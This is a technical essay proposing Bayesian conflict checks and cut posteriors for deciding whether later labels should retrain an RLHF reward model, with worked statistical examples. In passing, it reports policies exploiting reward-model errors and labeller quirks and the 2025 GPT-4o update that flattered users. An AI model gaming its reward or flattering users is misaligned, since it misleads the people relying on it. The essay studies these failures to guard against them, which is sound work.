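# Conflict checks for deciding when later training signals should stop updating a reward model

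## Reward models, policies and the feedback between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses, fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and then train the language model (the policy) to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Usually, people or an automated system then label the improved policy's outputs, the developers retrain the reward model on the new labels, and the process repeats. Bayesian statistics has a test for a similar situation, called a conflict check. It measures how surprisingly far a second source of data moves an estimate based on a first source, and statisticians use it to help decide whether the second source should influence the estimate at all. Nobody appears to have published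 an application of the test to a reward model.

Suppose a team has a reward model fitted to comparisons collected before any optimisation, a policy trained hard against that reward model, and a new batch of labels on the policy's outputs. The team must decide whether to train the reward model on the batch. The new labels cover kinds of response that the old data lack, which is a good reason to use them. But the policy's training favoured responses that score well. If the labellers share a weakness with the reward model, or if the labels don't come from careful people, training on the batch may move the reward model away from the preferences it should capture.

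### From comparisons to an optimised policy

The usual formula for learning from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. A reward model assigns a score r_φ(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x, where φ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r_φ(x, y₁) − r_φ(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

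*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), includes a real example of two answers compared by a user. The user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. Suppose a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the user's choice is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is 0.20. If the user had picked Zuma, the loss would have been 1.70 and training would have adjusted the scores much more strongly.

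Adding ten points to both scores does not change the result of this calculation. Comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress, so some changes to φ have no effect on any ranking. This matters when measuring how far φ has moved. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add a component that outputs a single number. If they train only that component, and it is linear, training reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

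The second stage trains the policy π. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They maximise

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each response, then average over the responses that the new policy gives. If the reference policy splits evenly between two answers and the new policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric: with the roles swapped, the same pair gives 0.51. The conflict check uses this quantity too, to compare distributions over parameters.

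*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, gives several reasons for the penalty, including keeping the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. How well the penalty does this depends heavily on its weight, β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact form of the policy that maximises the penalised objective, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. The optimised policy gives that response about 1.5% of the time with β = 1 and 69% of the time with β = 0.5.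 A team that had checked the reward model on a thousand outputs from the reference policy would have had about a 90% chance of never seeing the response.

The main argument for collecting more labels after optimisation is that the original model may rarely produce the bad responses that optimisation favours. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a stylised case in which K different bad responses share a small total probability ε under the original model. If labels correct the reward model only on the responses they cover, a team sampling from the original model needs more than roughly K/ε labels, up to a logarithmic factor, before it can safely optimise. Sampling from a distribution designed to reach the responses that optimisation might favour removes the 1/ε factor. They describe the usual defence as iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs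 and retrain the reward model between rounds, and they note that each round requires more annotation and another training run.

Retraining the reward model as the policy changes is as old as RLHF for language models. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. Labellers preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those of a policy trained on a fixed reward model 71% of the time, but retraining made no visible difference on simple style tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, that the reward and policy steps could repeat continuously, though most of their comparisons came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process that is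 rarely a single pass.

### Four ways back into the reward model

"Retrain on the policy's outputs" can refer to several quite different practices. They differ in who or what judges the outputs, and therefore in whether the new data add any information about human preferences.

The most informative practice is to have people compare the policy's outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed doing this indefinitely, mixing each new batch with the existing data and training a new reward model on the mixture, because a policy trained for high scores produces responses at the upper end of the scale, where the original comparisons were sparse. A controlled test supported this proposal. It compared two policies whose reward models were each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model used only original comparisons,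 while the second used an even split of original comparisons, comparisons of high-scoring samples and comparisons of the optimised policies' outputs. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

Fresh human labels have their own faults. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Their labellers liked this, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues warned that evaluation by the same pool of labellers shows only that the policy has fitted those labellers' judgements, and that training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks in the labelling process. So a person's label on an optimised output mixes new evidence about preferences with new evidence about the shortcuts that person takes.

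User ratings also come from people, but they measure something different. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply when they read it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds implicit signals, such as asking for another answer, closing the tab or typing something angry. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the update's combined changes had probably weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI added the ratings as an extra signal alongside the primary one, the episode is better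 evidence of a bias toward flattery in user ratings than of what happens when a team retrains a reward model on those ratings.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when an AI judge replaces human labelers, the reward model's target is another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. A judge trained on other people's preferences may still provide secondhand information that the reward model lacks. Labels from the system under training provide less. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), developers supply only prompts during reinforcement learning; the policy writes the responses, the reward model scores them, and those scores drive the reward model's own updates. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) builds training pairs from the policy's outputs before and after each update, so the quality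 of the pairs depends on whether the updates improved the policy.

Such methods can sharpen a reward model or fit it better to the responses it now has to score. But *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that retraining on labels derived from the original reward model's own scores gave only a limited gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper reported a larger gain from feeding in signals from the policy, and concluded that these signals added valuable new information. That seems right, but the information is about the policy, and nobody expresses a preference at any point in the process.

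The last practice uses the policy's outputs as training negatives. The reward model is then a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell good examples from the policy's attempts. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) labels human-written completions 1 and the model's own responses 0. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) keeps refitting the discriminator on recent responses, because one fitted only against the initial policy can end up rewarding cues that no longer separate the policy's outputs from human ones. The human demonstrations stay fixed throughout, so each refit adds information about the policy's current outputs but not about what people want. The label 0 means only that the policy wrote the response, whatever its quality. *GLARE* (2026) accordingly cautions against reading its discriminator's score as a policy-independent measure of quality. *CoRe* (2026), on video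 generation, describes a failure that can follow, in which the discriminator learns to detect realness and the generator drifts towards arbitrary real-looking clips. It reintroduced judgements of quality by adding real videos labelled as low quality.

How to interpret a large change in φ thus depends on the setting. A discriminator has to change as the policy changes, whereas a reward model that is supposed to track stable human preferences should change only as far as its earlier uncertainty allows.

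### Two modules and a cut

Deciding how far is too far requires a model of the uncertainty. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters before the data arrive. Bayes' rule reweights each possible value by how well it predicts the data, which gives the posterior. This assumes the model is roughly right. If the model is misspecified, meaning that it does not allow for the process that actually produced the data, more data can narrow the posterior around a wrong answer.

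Statisticians met a form of this problem in drug studies, which *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (Yu, Nott and Smith, 2021) cites among the first applications of the cut. Such a study has two parts, or modules. The first describes how the concentration of a drug in the bloodstream changes over time, and researchers can fit it to blood measurements. The second describes how that concentration affects the body, for example by changing blood pressure. The first module is fairly trustworthy, but the second is hard to specify realistically, and a joint analysis lets it influence the first. Suppose the effect levels off at high concentrations, but the second module treats the relationship as a straight line. The joint analysis can then fit the blood-pressure readings better by lowering its estimates of the peak concentrations, even though the lower estimates fit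 the blood samples worse.

The same structure fits the reward-model problem:

| Symbol | Drug study | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ | How the drug's concentration evolves | Parameters of the reward model |
| z | Blood concentration measurements | Original preference data |
| η | How concentration affects the body | Bias parameters: how the later signal departs from the preferences of interest |
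| w | Measured effects on the body | Later signal on the optimised policy's outputs |

The original data z depend on φ alone, while w depends on both φ and η. The full posterior, which uses everything, factorises as

p(φ, η | z, w) = p(φ | z, w) p(η | φ, w).

The cut posterior changes one factor:

p_cut(φ, η | z, w) = p(φ | z) p(η | φ, w).

Under the cut, the later data w does not affect the estimate of φ. It still informs η, and uncertainty about φ carries over into the estimate of η. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) writes out the term that the cut removes. In the full posterior, p(φ | z, w) is proportional to p(φ | z) multiplied by ∫ p(w | φ, η) p(η | φ) dη, the probability of the later data given φ, averaged over possible biases. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) calls the corresponding term in its own two-module model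 the "feedback" term, and cutting feedback means dropping it.

A small example from Yu and colleagues shows how much the term can matter. An analyst wants to estimate φ, whose true value is 0. The trusted source z consists of 100 observations centred on φ. The second source w has 1,000 observations centred on φ + η, where η is a bias whose true value is 1. The analyst is confident that the bias is small and gives it a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both sample averages equal their true values, one can work out the answers by hand. The cut posterior for φ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10. The full posterior splits the discrepancy almost evenly between φ and η, which gives φ a mean of 0.47, further from the truth, with a smaller standard deviation of 0.07. An analyst who pooled the two sources with no bias parameter would get 0.91 with a standard deviation of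 0.03.

That pooled analysis most closely matches ordinary iterated RLHF, in which developers fit one reward model to old and new comparisons together. Pooling is the better choice when the later labels reflect the same preferences as the earlier ones, because it then gives the most precise estimate, while the cut discards good data. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) treats the choice as a continuum, with partial cuts that interpolate between the cut and full posteriors. Another reason to cut, which has little to do with accuracy, is that separating modules helps parameters keep their intended meaning, as Yu and colleagues note. If a reward model gradually learns whatever makes users click the thumbs-up button, it may predict clicks very well, but φ no longer describes what the team set out to measure.

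### What "stop" can mean

A team that finds its two sources in conflict may decide to stop, but it could be stopping any of three things.

One option is to stop updating the reward model, which is the decision the cut posterior represents. φ is estimated from the original data alone, and the later signal is used only to study the bias. Freezing the reward model alone can make matters worse, because the policy can keep training against it. If training continues, the policy drifts further from the data the reward model was trained on, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that the scores can then become miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

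A team can also stop optimising the policy without deciding what to do with the new labels. The usual reason to stop is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls. The team might still want to train the reward model on the new labels, because they cover the region where it went wrong.

Discarding an update after it has been made is a separate decision, usually based on the policy's performance. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for making this decision in robots and self-driving systems that train on their own experience. The rule compares each retrained policy with its predecessor in paired trials, under test conditions hidden from the training loop, and updates a confidence interval for the difference in score after each pair. It keeps the new policy only if the whole interval rises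 above zero, and rolls back if the result is still undecided when the trial budget runs out. On driving policies whose true gain was known, it accepted 11 of the 12 that had improved and none of the 59 that had got worse. It does not need to locate the fault, which might lie in the reward model, the labels or the optimiser.

Rolling back a model does not always undo the update. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours because the faulty version was a single release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later problem that was harder to undo. It traced a habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors to a reward signal meant for one optional chatbot personality. The habit spread beyond that personality, and the training data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many examples of it. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5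 had started training before anyone found the cause, so its developers had to add an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool to reduce mentions of goblins.

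## The conflict check in Bayesian statistics

The conflict check descends from a test of Bayesian models that the statistician George Box proposed in 1980. A Bayesian model implies a distribution for the data before any are observed, called the prior predictive distribution. To sample from it, one draws parameter values from the prior and simulates a dataset from them. Box compared the real data with this distribution. If only 1% of simulated datasets are at least as extreme as the real one by some chosen measure, the tail probability (or p-value) is 0.01, and the analyst has reason to doubt the model.

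A low tail probability can mean that no parameter value makes the data likely, in which case the likelihood, the part of the model connecting parameters to data, is wrong. It can also mean that some values fit well but the prior gave them almost no weight, which statisticians call prior-data conflict. In 2006 Evans and Moshonov narrowed Box's method to detect only prior-data conflict. Their version uses a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about the parameters. For normal data with a known variance, the sample mean is one such statistic. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) explains that the likelihood should be checked first, because there is no point in checking the prior of a failed model, and that the two checks should be kept separate so that a failure shows whether the likelihood or the prior is at fault.

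Similar reasoning can check whether two sources of data conflict. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, split a shared parameter into two copies and learned each copy from a different part of the evidence. They then calculated how far zero lay in the tails of the distribution of the difference between the copies. One of their models combined 12 sources to estimate HIV prevalence among women at prenatal clinics. Two of the sources, one on how many women injected drugs and one on HIV prevalence among those women, conflicted with the rest of the evidence. In a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England, they found signs of conflict for children but none for adults, whose blood-test estimates were so uncertain that almost nothing could have conflicted with them.

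Each split requires another run of the model, and a thorough search involves many tests, some of which will flag a conflict by chance. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) addresses the problem of these false positives. Estimating a copy from one source alone also requires a prior that adds no information, which can be hard to choose.

*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, using the KL divergence or a related divergence, and compares that distance with the distances produced by simulated data. One example uses deaths in complex children's surgery at 12 hospitals, including the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which was the subject of a public inquiry. The check tests whether each hospital's death rate was surprisingly high given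 the spread across hospitals. Bristol's tail probability was 0.010, and the next lowest was 0.173. When each hospital's own data were left out of the estimate of the spread, the figures were 0.002 and 0.123.

Yu and colleagues (first released in 2021, published in *Statistical Science* in 2023) applied this check to the two-module problem. They treated the estimate from the trusted data, p(φ | z), as the prior and the suspect source w as the new data.

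### The statistic and its tail probability

The check statistic is the divergence between what the analyst believes about φ after seeing both sources and what the analyst believed after seeing z alone:

T(w | z) = KL(p(φ | z, w) ‖ p(φ | z)).

This is also the divergence between the entire full posterior and the entire cut posterior, including their beliefs about the bias η. The two posteriors share the factor p(η | φ, w), which cancels when one takes the ratio:

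log [p(φ, η | z, w) / p_cut(φ, η | z, w)]
= log [p(φ | z, w) p(η | φ, w)] − log [p(φ | z) p(η | φ, w)]
= log [p(φ | z, w) / p(φ | z)].

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the full posterior. The quantity does not depend on η, so averaging it over φ and η gives the same result as averaging over φ alone, which is T. The check therefore needs no separate measure of disagreement about the bias. Yu and colleagues also prove that, of all joint distributions with p(φ | z) as the marginal for φ, the cut posterior is closest to the full posterior when the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction.

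Bayes' rule gives another way to read T. Write p(w | φ) for the probability of the later data given φ, averaged over possible biases. Then p(φ | z, w) = p(φ | z) p(w | φ) / p(w | z), and substituting this into the definition gives

T(w | z) = E[log p(w | φ)] − log p(w | z),

where the average is over the full posterior. T is therefore the gain in the log probability of w that comes from letting w adjust φ. A large gain means that w was improbable under the old estimate of φ and became much more probable once φ had moved.

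T has no natural threshold. Any informative dataset will move the estimate, and a large one may move it a long way without contradicting anything. The check therefore compares the observed T with the values that the model itself predicts, through the tail probability

p = Pr(T(W | z) ≥ T(w | z)),

where W is a simulated dataset drawn from p(w | z). That distribution covers every source of uncertainty the model recognises, including what z leaves unsettled about φ, what the prior allows for η, and the noise in w. Nott and colleagues warn against treating p as a measure of evidence. They regard it as a calibration, a way of putting the observed divergence on a scale that an analyst can interpret.

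T also counts a gain in precision as movement. Nott and colleagues give an example with an unknown proportion and a uniform prior, which favours no value over any other. One of their divergences still indicates a conflict when the observed proportion is close to 0 or 1, which they admit seems strange. This happens because an observed proportion near 0 or 1 gives a more precise estimate than one in the middle, so the posterior becomes unusually narrow.

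### Running the check

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fit the model to z, which gives p(φ | z).
2. Update that estimate with the real w and compute T.
3. Draw φ from p(φ | z) and η from its prior given φ, then use them to simulate a dataset W with the same structure as w.
4. Update p(φ | z) with W in place of w and compute T again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The estimated tail probability is the share of simulated values of T that are at least as large as the real one.

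With 100 simulations, the analyst has to compute the full posterior 101 times. The standard tool for computing posteriors, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws a long sequence of correlated samples and can be slow. In an archaeological application by Yu and colleagues, 100,000 iterations for the first module alone took 21 hours. A hundred such runs in sequence would take almost three months.

Variational inference replaces the sampling with an optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This is usually much faster, and with a convenient family it also removes the need to estimate T by simulation. If the approximations to p(φ | z) and p(φ | z, w) are both normal, with means μ_z and μ_y and covariance matrices Σ_z and Σ_y, then

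T = ½ { log(|Σ_z| / |Σ_y|) + tr(Σ_z⁻¹ Σ_y) − d + (μ_y − μ_z)ᵀ Σ_z⁻¹ (μ_y − μ_z) },

where d is the number of parameters in φ. The last term is the squared distance that the estimate has moved, measured in units of the original uncertainty. The other terms record the change in the size and shape of that uncertainty.

When the normal approximation is poor, this formula gives the wrong value for the divergence. Yu and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because an analyst may choose any sensible statistic for a model check, and computing this one in the same way for the real and simulated data keeps the comparison fair. Their argument supports the check's calibration, but a check based on a bad approximation may still miss the kind of conflict the analyst cares about.

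Much of the cut-model work of 2025 and 2026 has also been about computation. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) uses neural networks to compute a cut posterior for an analyst who doesn't have the first module's data. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation in Bayesian Two-Step Procedures* (2025) compares this method, on small datasets with missing values, with an iterative one that reweights existing samples. The iterative method came closer to MCMC on average for the posterior mean, the standard deviation and both quantiles tested. These methods reduce the computation needed for a single cut posterior, but the conflict check also requires computing the full posterior repeatedly.

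### A worked example

We can work through the biased-sample example from the previous section exactly. The 100 trusted observations average 0, the 1,000 suspect ones average 1, and every observation has a variance of 1. The priors for φ and η have precisions (the reciprocals of their variances) of 1 and 100, so the prior standard deviation of the bias is again 0.1.

After z alone, the precision of φ is 1 + 100 = 101 and its mean is 0. As a measurement of φ, the average of w has a variance of 1/100 for the unknown bias plus 1/1,000 for sampling noise. That is 0.011 in total, or a precision of 90.9. The full posterior therefore has a precision of 191.9 and a mean of 90.9/191.9 = 0.474. With a single parameter, the formula for T becomes

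T = ½ { log(191.9/101) + 101/191.9 − 1 + 101 × 0.474² } ≈ 0.084 + 11.33 ≈ 11.4.

The narrowing of the posterior contributes only 0.084, and the shift in the mean accounts for the rest.

For the reference distribution, the model predicts that the average of w will be normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/101 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 = 0.0209, so a standard deviation of 0.145. The 0.084 is the same for every simulated dataset, because in this model the posterior's width depends on the sample sizes and not on the values observed. The shift in the mean is proportional to the average of w. It follows that

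T(W | z) = 0.084 + 0.237 χ²₁,

where χ²₁ is a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, the square of a standard normal variable. The model thus expects T to be about 0.32 on average. To reach 11.4, the average of w has to lie 6.9 standard deviations from its predicted value, which has a probability of about 5 in a trillion.

In this case the check amounts to an ordinary two-sided test of whether the average of w matches the model's prediction. Nott and colleagues found the same in the simplest normal model, where their check and Evans and Moshonov's give identical tail probabilities. The example also supports the claim that a crude approximation can be good enough. Yu and colleagues ran it with an approximation that treats φ and η as independent, which makes the variance of φ in the full posterior almost six times too small. Using that variance raises T from 11.4 to 12.1, but it shifts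 every simulated value by the same amount, so the tail probability doesn't change.

The prior for the bias matters far more. The table keeps the data fixed and varies only the standard deviation of that prior.

| Standard deviation of the bias prior | Full posterior mean of φ | T | Tail probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 11.4 | 5 in a trillion |
| 0.2 | 0.195 | 1.9 | 9 in a million |
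| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

In the last row the prior precision of the bias is 1, the same as for φ, so an average of 1 in the suspect data is unremarkable and the check raises no alarm. The full posterior attributes nearly all of the discrepancy to bias, estimating η at 0.99, and φ moves by slightly less than 0.01. Cutting would gain little here, because the analyst's prior already allows for this much bias in w.

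The row for 0.5 shows surprise without much damage. The tail probability is at the conventional threshold of 0.05, but φ has moved by only 0.038, well under half of its standard deviation. Similarly, *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) notes that an analyst who finds a conflict with an ordinary prior may not need to do anything, because the data sometimes swamp the prior. It therefore makes sense to look at how far the estimate moved as well as at the tail probability.

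Collecting more of the suspect data barely makes the check more sensitive. With the original prior, an alarm at the 5% level requires the average of w to lie at least 0.283 from its predicted value. An unlimited number of biased observations would reduce that distance only to 0.277. The remaining uncertainty is about φ and the bias, and more observations of w can't separate the two. More trusted data or more precise knowledge of the bias would help.

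### Human papillomavirus and cervical cancer

Yu and colleagues also applied the check to real data on human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. The trusted source z gives the number of women infected with high-risk HPV in a survey sample from each of 13 countries. The suspect source w gives the number of cervical cancer cases in each country during follow-up. The second module is a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which the logarithm of the cancer rate rises linearly with HPV prevalence. Its intercept and slope make up η. The slope is the quantity of interest, and statisticians suspect that the relationship is not linear.

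If it is, the full posterior can improve the fit by shifting the prevalence estimates away from the survey's findings. The observed T was larger than all 100 simulated values. That result is compatible with a true tail probability of up to about 3%, so the simulations establish a conflict but not how extreme it is. The priors for the intercept and slope were very wide, which would have hidden the conflict in the biased-sample example. They didn't hide it here, presumably because the same intercept and slope have to fit the cancer rates of 13 countries.

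As a control, Yu and colleagues simulated a dataset from the model, using parameter values estimated from the real data. The straight line was correct for this dataset by construction, and the observed T was not unusual under its reference distribution. This is reassuring, but estimating how often the check gives false alarms would take many such datasets.

They also reported that computing the HPV cut posterior took 68 seconds with variational inference and 14 minutes with a two-stage Monte Carlo method. Neither time includes the conflict check and its repeated refits.

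A single value of T for 13 prevalences also doesn't show which estimates moved. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same data and plotted the estimates for two of the countries. The full posterior agreed with the survey for one country but not for the other.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means that z, w and the assumptions connecting them don't fit together, but it doesn't identify the faulty part. Reversing the roles of the two sources in the biased-sample example shows this. Suppose an analyst trusts the 1,000 observations and believes that the 100 may carry a small bias, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The check now measures how surprisingly the 100 observations move an estimate based on the 1,000. The tail probability is again about 5 in a trillion, but cutting now leaves φ at 1.00 instead of at 0, as in the original version.

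The data and the alarm are the same in both versions, but the answers differ because the analysts began with different views about which source measures φ directly. Those views have to come from outside the check, such as from knowledge of how each source was collected. In the drug studies, researchers had reason to trust the concentration module before they compared any posteriors.

Even when the analyst suspects the right source, an alarm can have several causes. The prior for the bias may be too narrow, as in the worked example, or the likelihood for w may have the wrong form, as statisticians suspect in the HPV study. The first module may also be wrong, in which case the cut shields a bad estimate from the other source. Presanis and colleagues therefore describe their diagnostic as a pointer to where further analysis is needed. The analyst then has to find the cause of the conflict. Presanis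 and colleagues list several remedies, including modelling the bias explicitly, allowing for extra variation and excluding a source. In the worked example, widening the prior for the bias removes the conflict and keeps both sources in the model.

### Other ways to decide whether to cut

An analyst can also choose between posteriors by how well they predict. Jacob and colleagues score each candidate by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data, so higher scores are better. They tested this rule on the biased-sample design used above. For predicting z, the posterior based on z alone scored −144.5 and the full posterior −165.0, which favours the cut. The full posterior was better at predicting w, scoring −1,423 against −1,443 for the cut posterior. The HPV data showed the same pattern, with the cut posterior scoring about 10 points higher on infections and about 109 points lower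 on cancer cases.

So analysts can use prediction to settle the question only after deciding what to predict. Jacob and colleagues recommend choosing the distribution for φ that best predicts z, and then, among the joint posteriors that keep this distribution, the one that best predicts w. In both examples this leads to the cut, however much worse it predicts w. The recommendation depends on φ having the meaning it was given in the first module. They point out that using one symbol in two modules is an assumption, because if one of the modules is wrong, the value of φ that fits the second may not be the quantity that the first was built to measure.

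Their rule also did well in a simulation where a treatment had no effect on the outcome. The first module correctly described who received the treatment, but the second module was wrong. The rule selected the cut posterior, which estimated the effect at close to zero, while the full posterior drifted towards a negative effect.

*Semi-Modular Inference* (Carmona and Nicholls, 2020) introduced compromises between the cut posterior and the full posterior, controlled by an influence parameter between 0 and 1, written λ here. When learning φ, the method raises the likelihood of w to the power λ, so a smaller λ gives w less influence. It then estimates η given that φ, using the full likelihood of w. Setting λ to 0 gives the cut posterior, and setting it to 1 gives the full posterior. Carmona and Nicholls choose λ by estimating how well each resulting posterior would predict new data.

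They tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a smaller and noisier biased-sample design: 25 trusted observations, 50 biased ones and a prior that understated the bias. The best λ lay strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of the datasets. Compared with the cut posterior, the chosen version estimated φ more accurately in 46% of datasets, equally well in 53.8% and less accurately in 0.2%. The cut posterior was more accurate than the full posterior in 61.7%. In this design, a complete cut often discarded useful information. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extended partial cuts to copula models, which join separately specified distributions into a joint one.

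*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. When the trusted module has little data of its own, a limited contribution from a suspect one can reduce uncertainty without adding much bias. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, mentioned in the previous section for its partial cuts, gives a rule for this trade-off that combines the cut and full posteriors to reduce the expected error of the estimate. It proves that under general conditions the combination is more accurate than the cut posterior alone.

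Decisions based on expected error can differ from decisions based on surprise, as the worked example shows. With the original prior for the bias and a true φ of 0, the cut posterior's mean has a lower average squared error than the full posterior's whenever the true bias exceeds about 0.17. At that bias, a check with a 5% threshold would raise an alarm in only about 15% of datasets. With no bias, it would raise one in fewer than 1%, because the reference distribution already allows for some bias. In this example, the check rarely gives a false alarm, but it often misses a bias large enough that cutting would give the better estimate.

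The archaeological application produced a sharper disagreement. The data record nitrogen levels in crops from ancient sites in northern Mesopotamia, and the hypothesis was that larger settlements farmed more land with less manure. The manuring levels were missing and had to be inferred, partly from a crude model relating them to site size. Yu and colleagues could not run their check here, because w consisted of fixed facts about the sites and the model gave no distribution from which to simulate it. They instead compared the manuring levels inferred under the cut and full posteriors, found that they differed greatly, and took this as support for cutting. Carmona and Nicholls, with somewhat different priors, found that λ = 0.82 gave the best predictions, which is much closer to the full posterior than to the cut. At that setting the Bayes factor, a measure of the strength of evidence, favoured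 the hypothesis by 117 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 under the cut. Both findings can be right, since a crude module can shift an estimate substantially and still carry information that improves predictions.

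## Building the check for a reward model

The parts of a conflict check for reward models exist in published work, but nobody appears to have combined them. The construction below is therefore a proposal, and the numbers in its examples are calculated, not measured in experiments on a trained model.

The work with the closest name is *Targeting Misalignment* (2025), which studies a strong language model that developers fine-tune against a reward model trained on noisy or limited preference data. It scores the cases where the language model strongly disagrees with the reward model, and argues that neither model has enough knowledge in many of those cases. A conflict check instead compares two estimates of a single reward model's parameters φ, one from the original comparisons z and one from both z and the later labels w.

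The prior on the bias parameters η takes the most thought, because it has to give a plausible size for each way the later labels may differ from the preferences the team cares about.

### A likelihood for the later signal

The check simulates later labels, so it needs p(w | φ, η), a formula for the probability of each possible label given the reward parameters and the bias. For new human comparisons, a natural choice is the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra term:

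P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r_φ(x, y₁) − r_φ(x, y₂) + ηᵀ[b(x, y₁) − b(x, y₂)]).

Here b is a list of properties of a response that may sway labellers for the wrong reasons, such as its length or how much it flatters the user. If η is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses a different label model, whose extra parameters could also serve as η. It multiplies the reward gap by a scale that depends on the labeller's characteristics, such as education or age. A large positive scale describes someone who reliably picks the better answer, and a negative one someone who tends to pick the worse. Part of the scale has to be known in advance, because otherwise doubling every reward and halving every scale would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

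That model suits careless or hostile labellers, but it can't describe a labeller who consistently picks the more flattering of two equally good answers, because a reward gap of zero gives even odds at any scale. The additive term can describe that preference, and it is also easier to fit when the reward is linear in φ, because the posterior then has a single peak. By contrast, Liu and colleagues show that their likelihood may not be convex in both sets of parameters at once.

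Thumbs-up ratings are harder to handle. Each rating concerns one response, but comparisons determine only differences in reward, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. If each prompt has its own unknown baseline, a single rating gives no information about which of two answers is better, so the analyst has to assume something about how baselines vary. Most users never click, and those who do may differ from the rest, so the likelihood has to account for this too.

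A rise in the policy's reward score provides no likelihood. Suppose the average score rises from 1 to 4 during training. Each score is computed from φ and the response, so once those two are fixed, the score has no randomness for a probability to describe. The increase shows that the optimiser has found responses that score well, which it would do whether or not people liked them.

Turning the scores into labels doesn't solve this. If the team draws labels from the reward model's own predicted probabilities, the check will almost always pass, and the posterior for φ will narrow without any human judgments. If the team always labels the higher-scoring response the winner, the check may raise a false alarm. With a reward gap of 1, the model predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A 100% win rate in the labels implies a larger gap, so the estimate of φ moves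 even though no person has disagreed with it.

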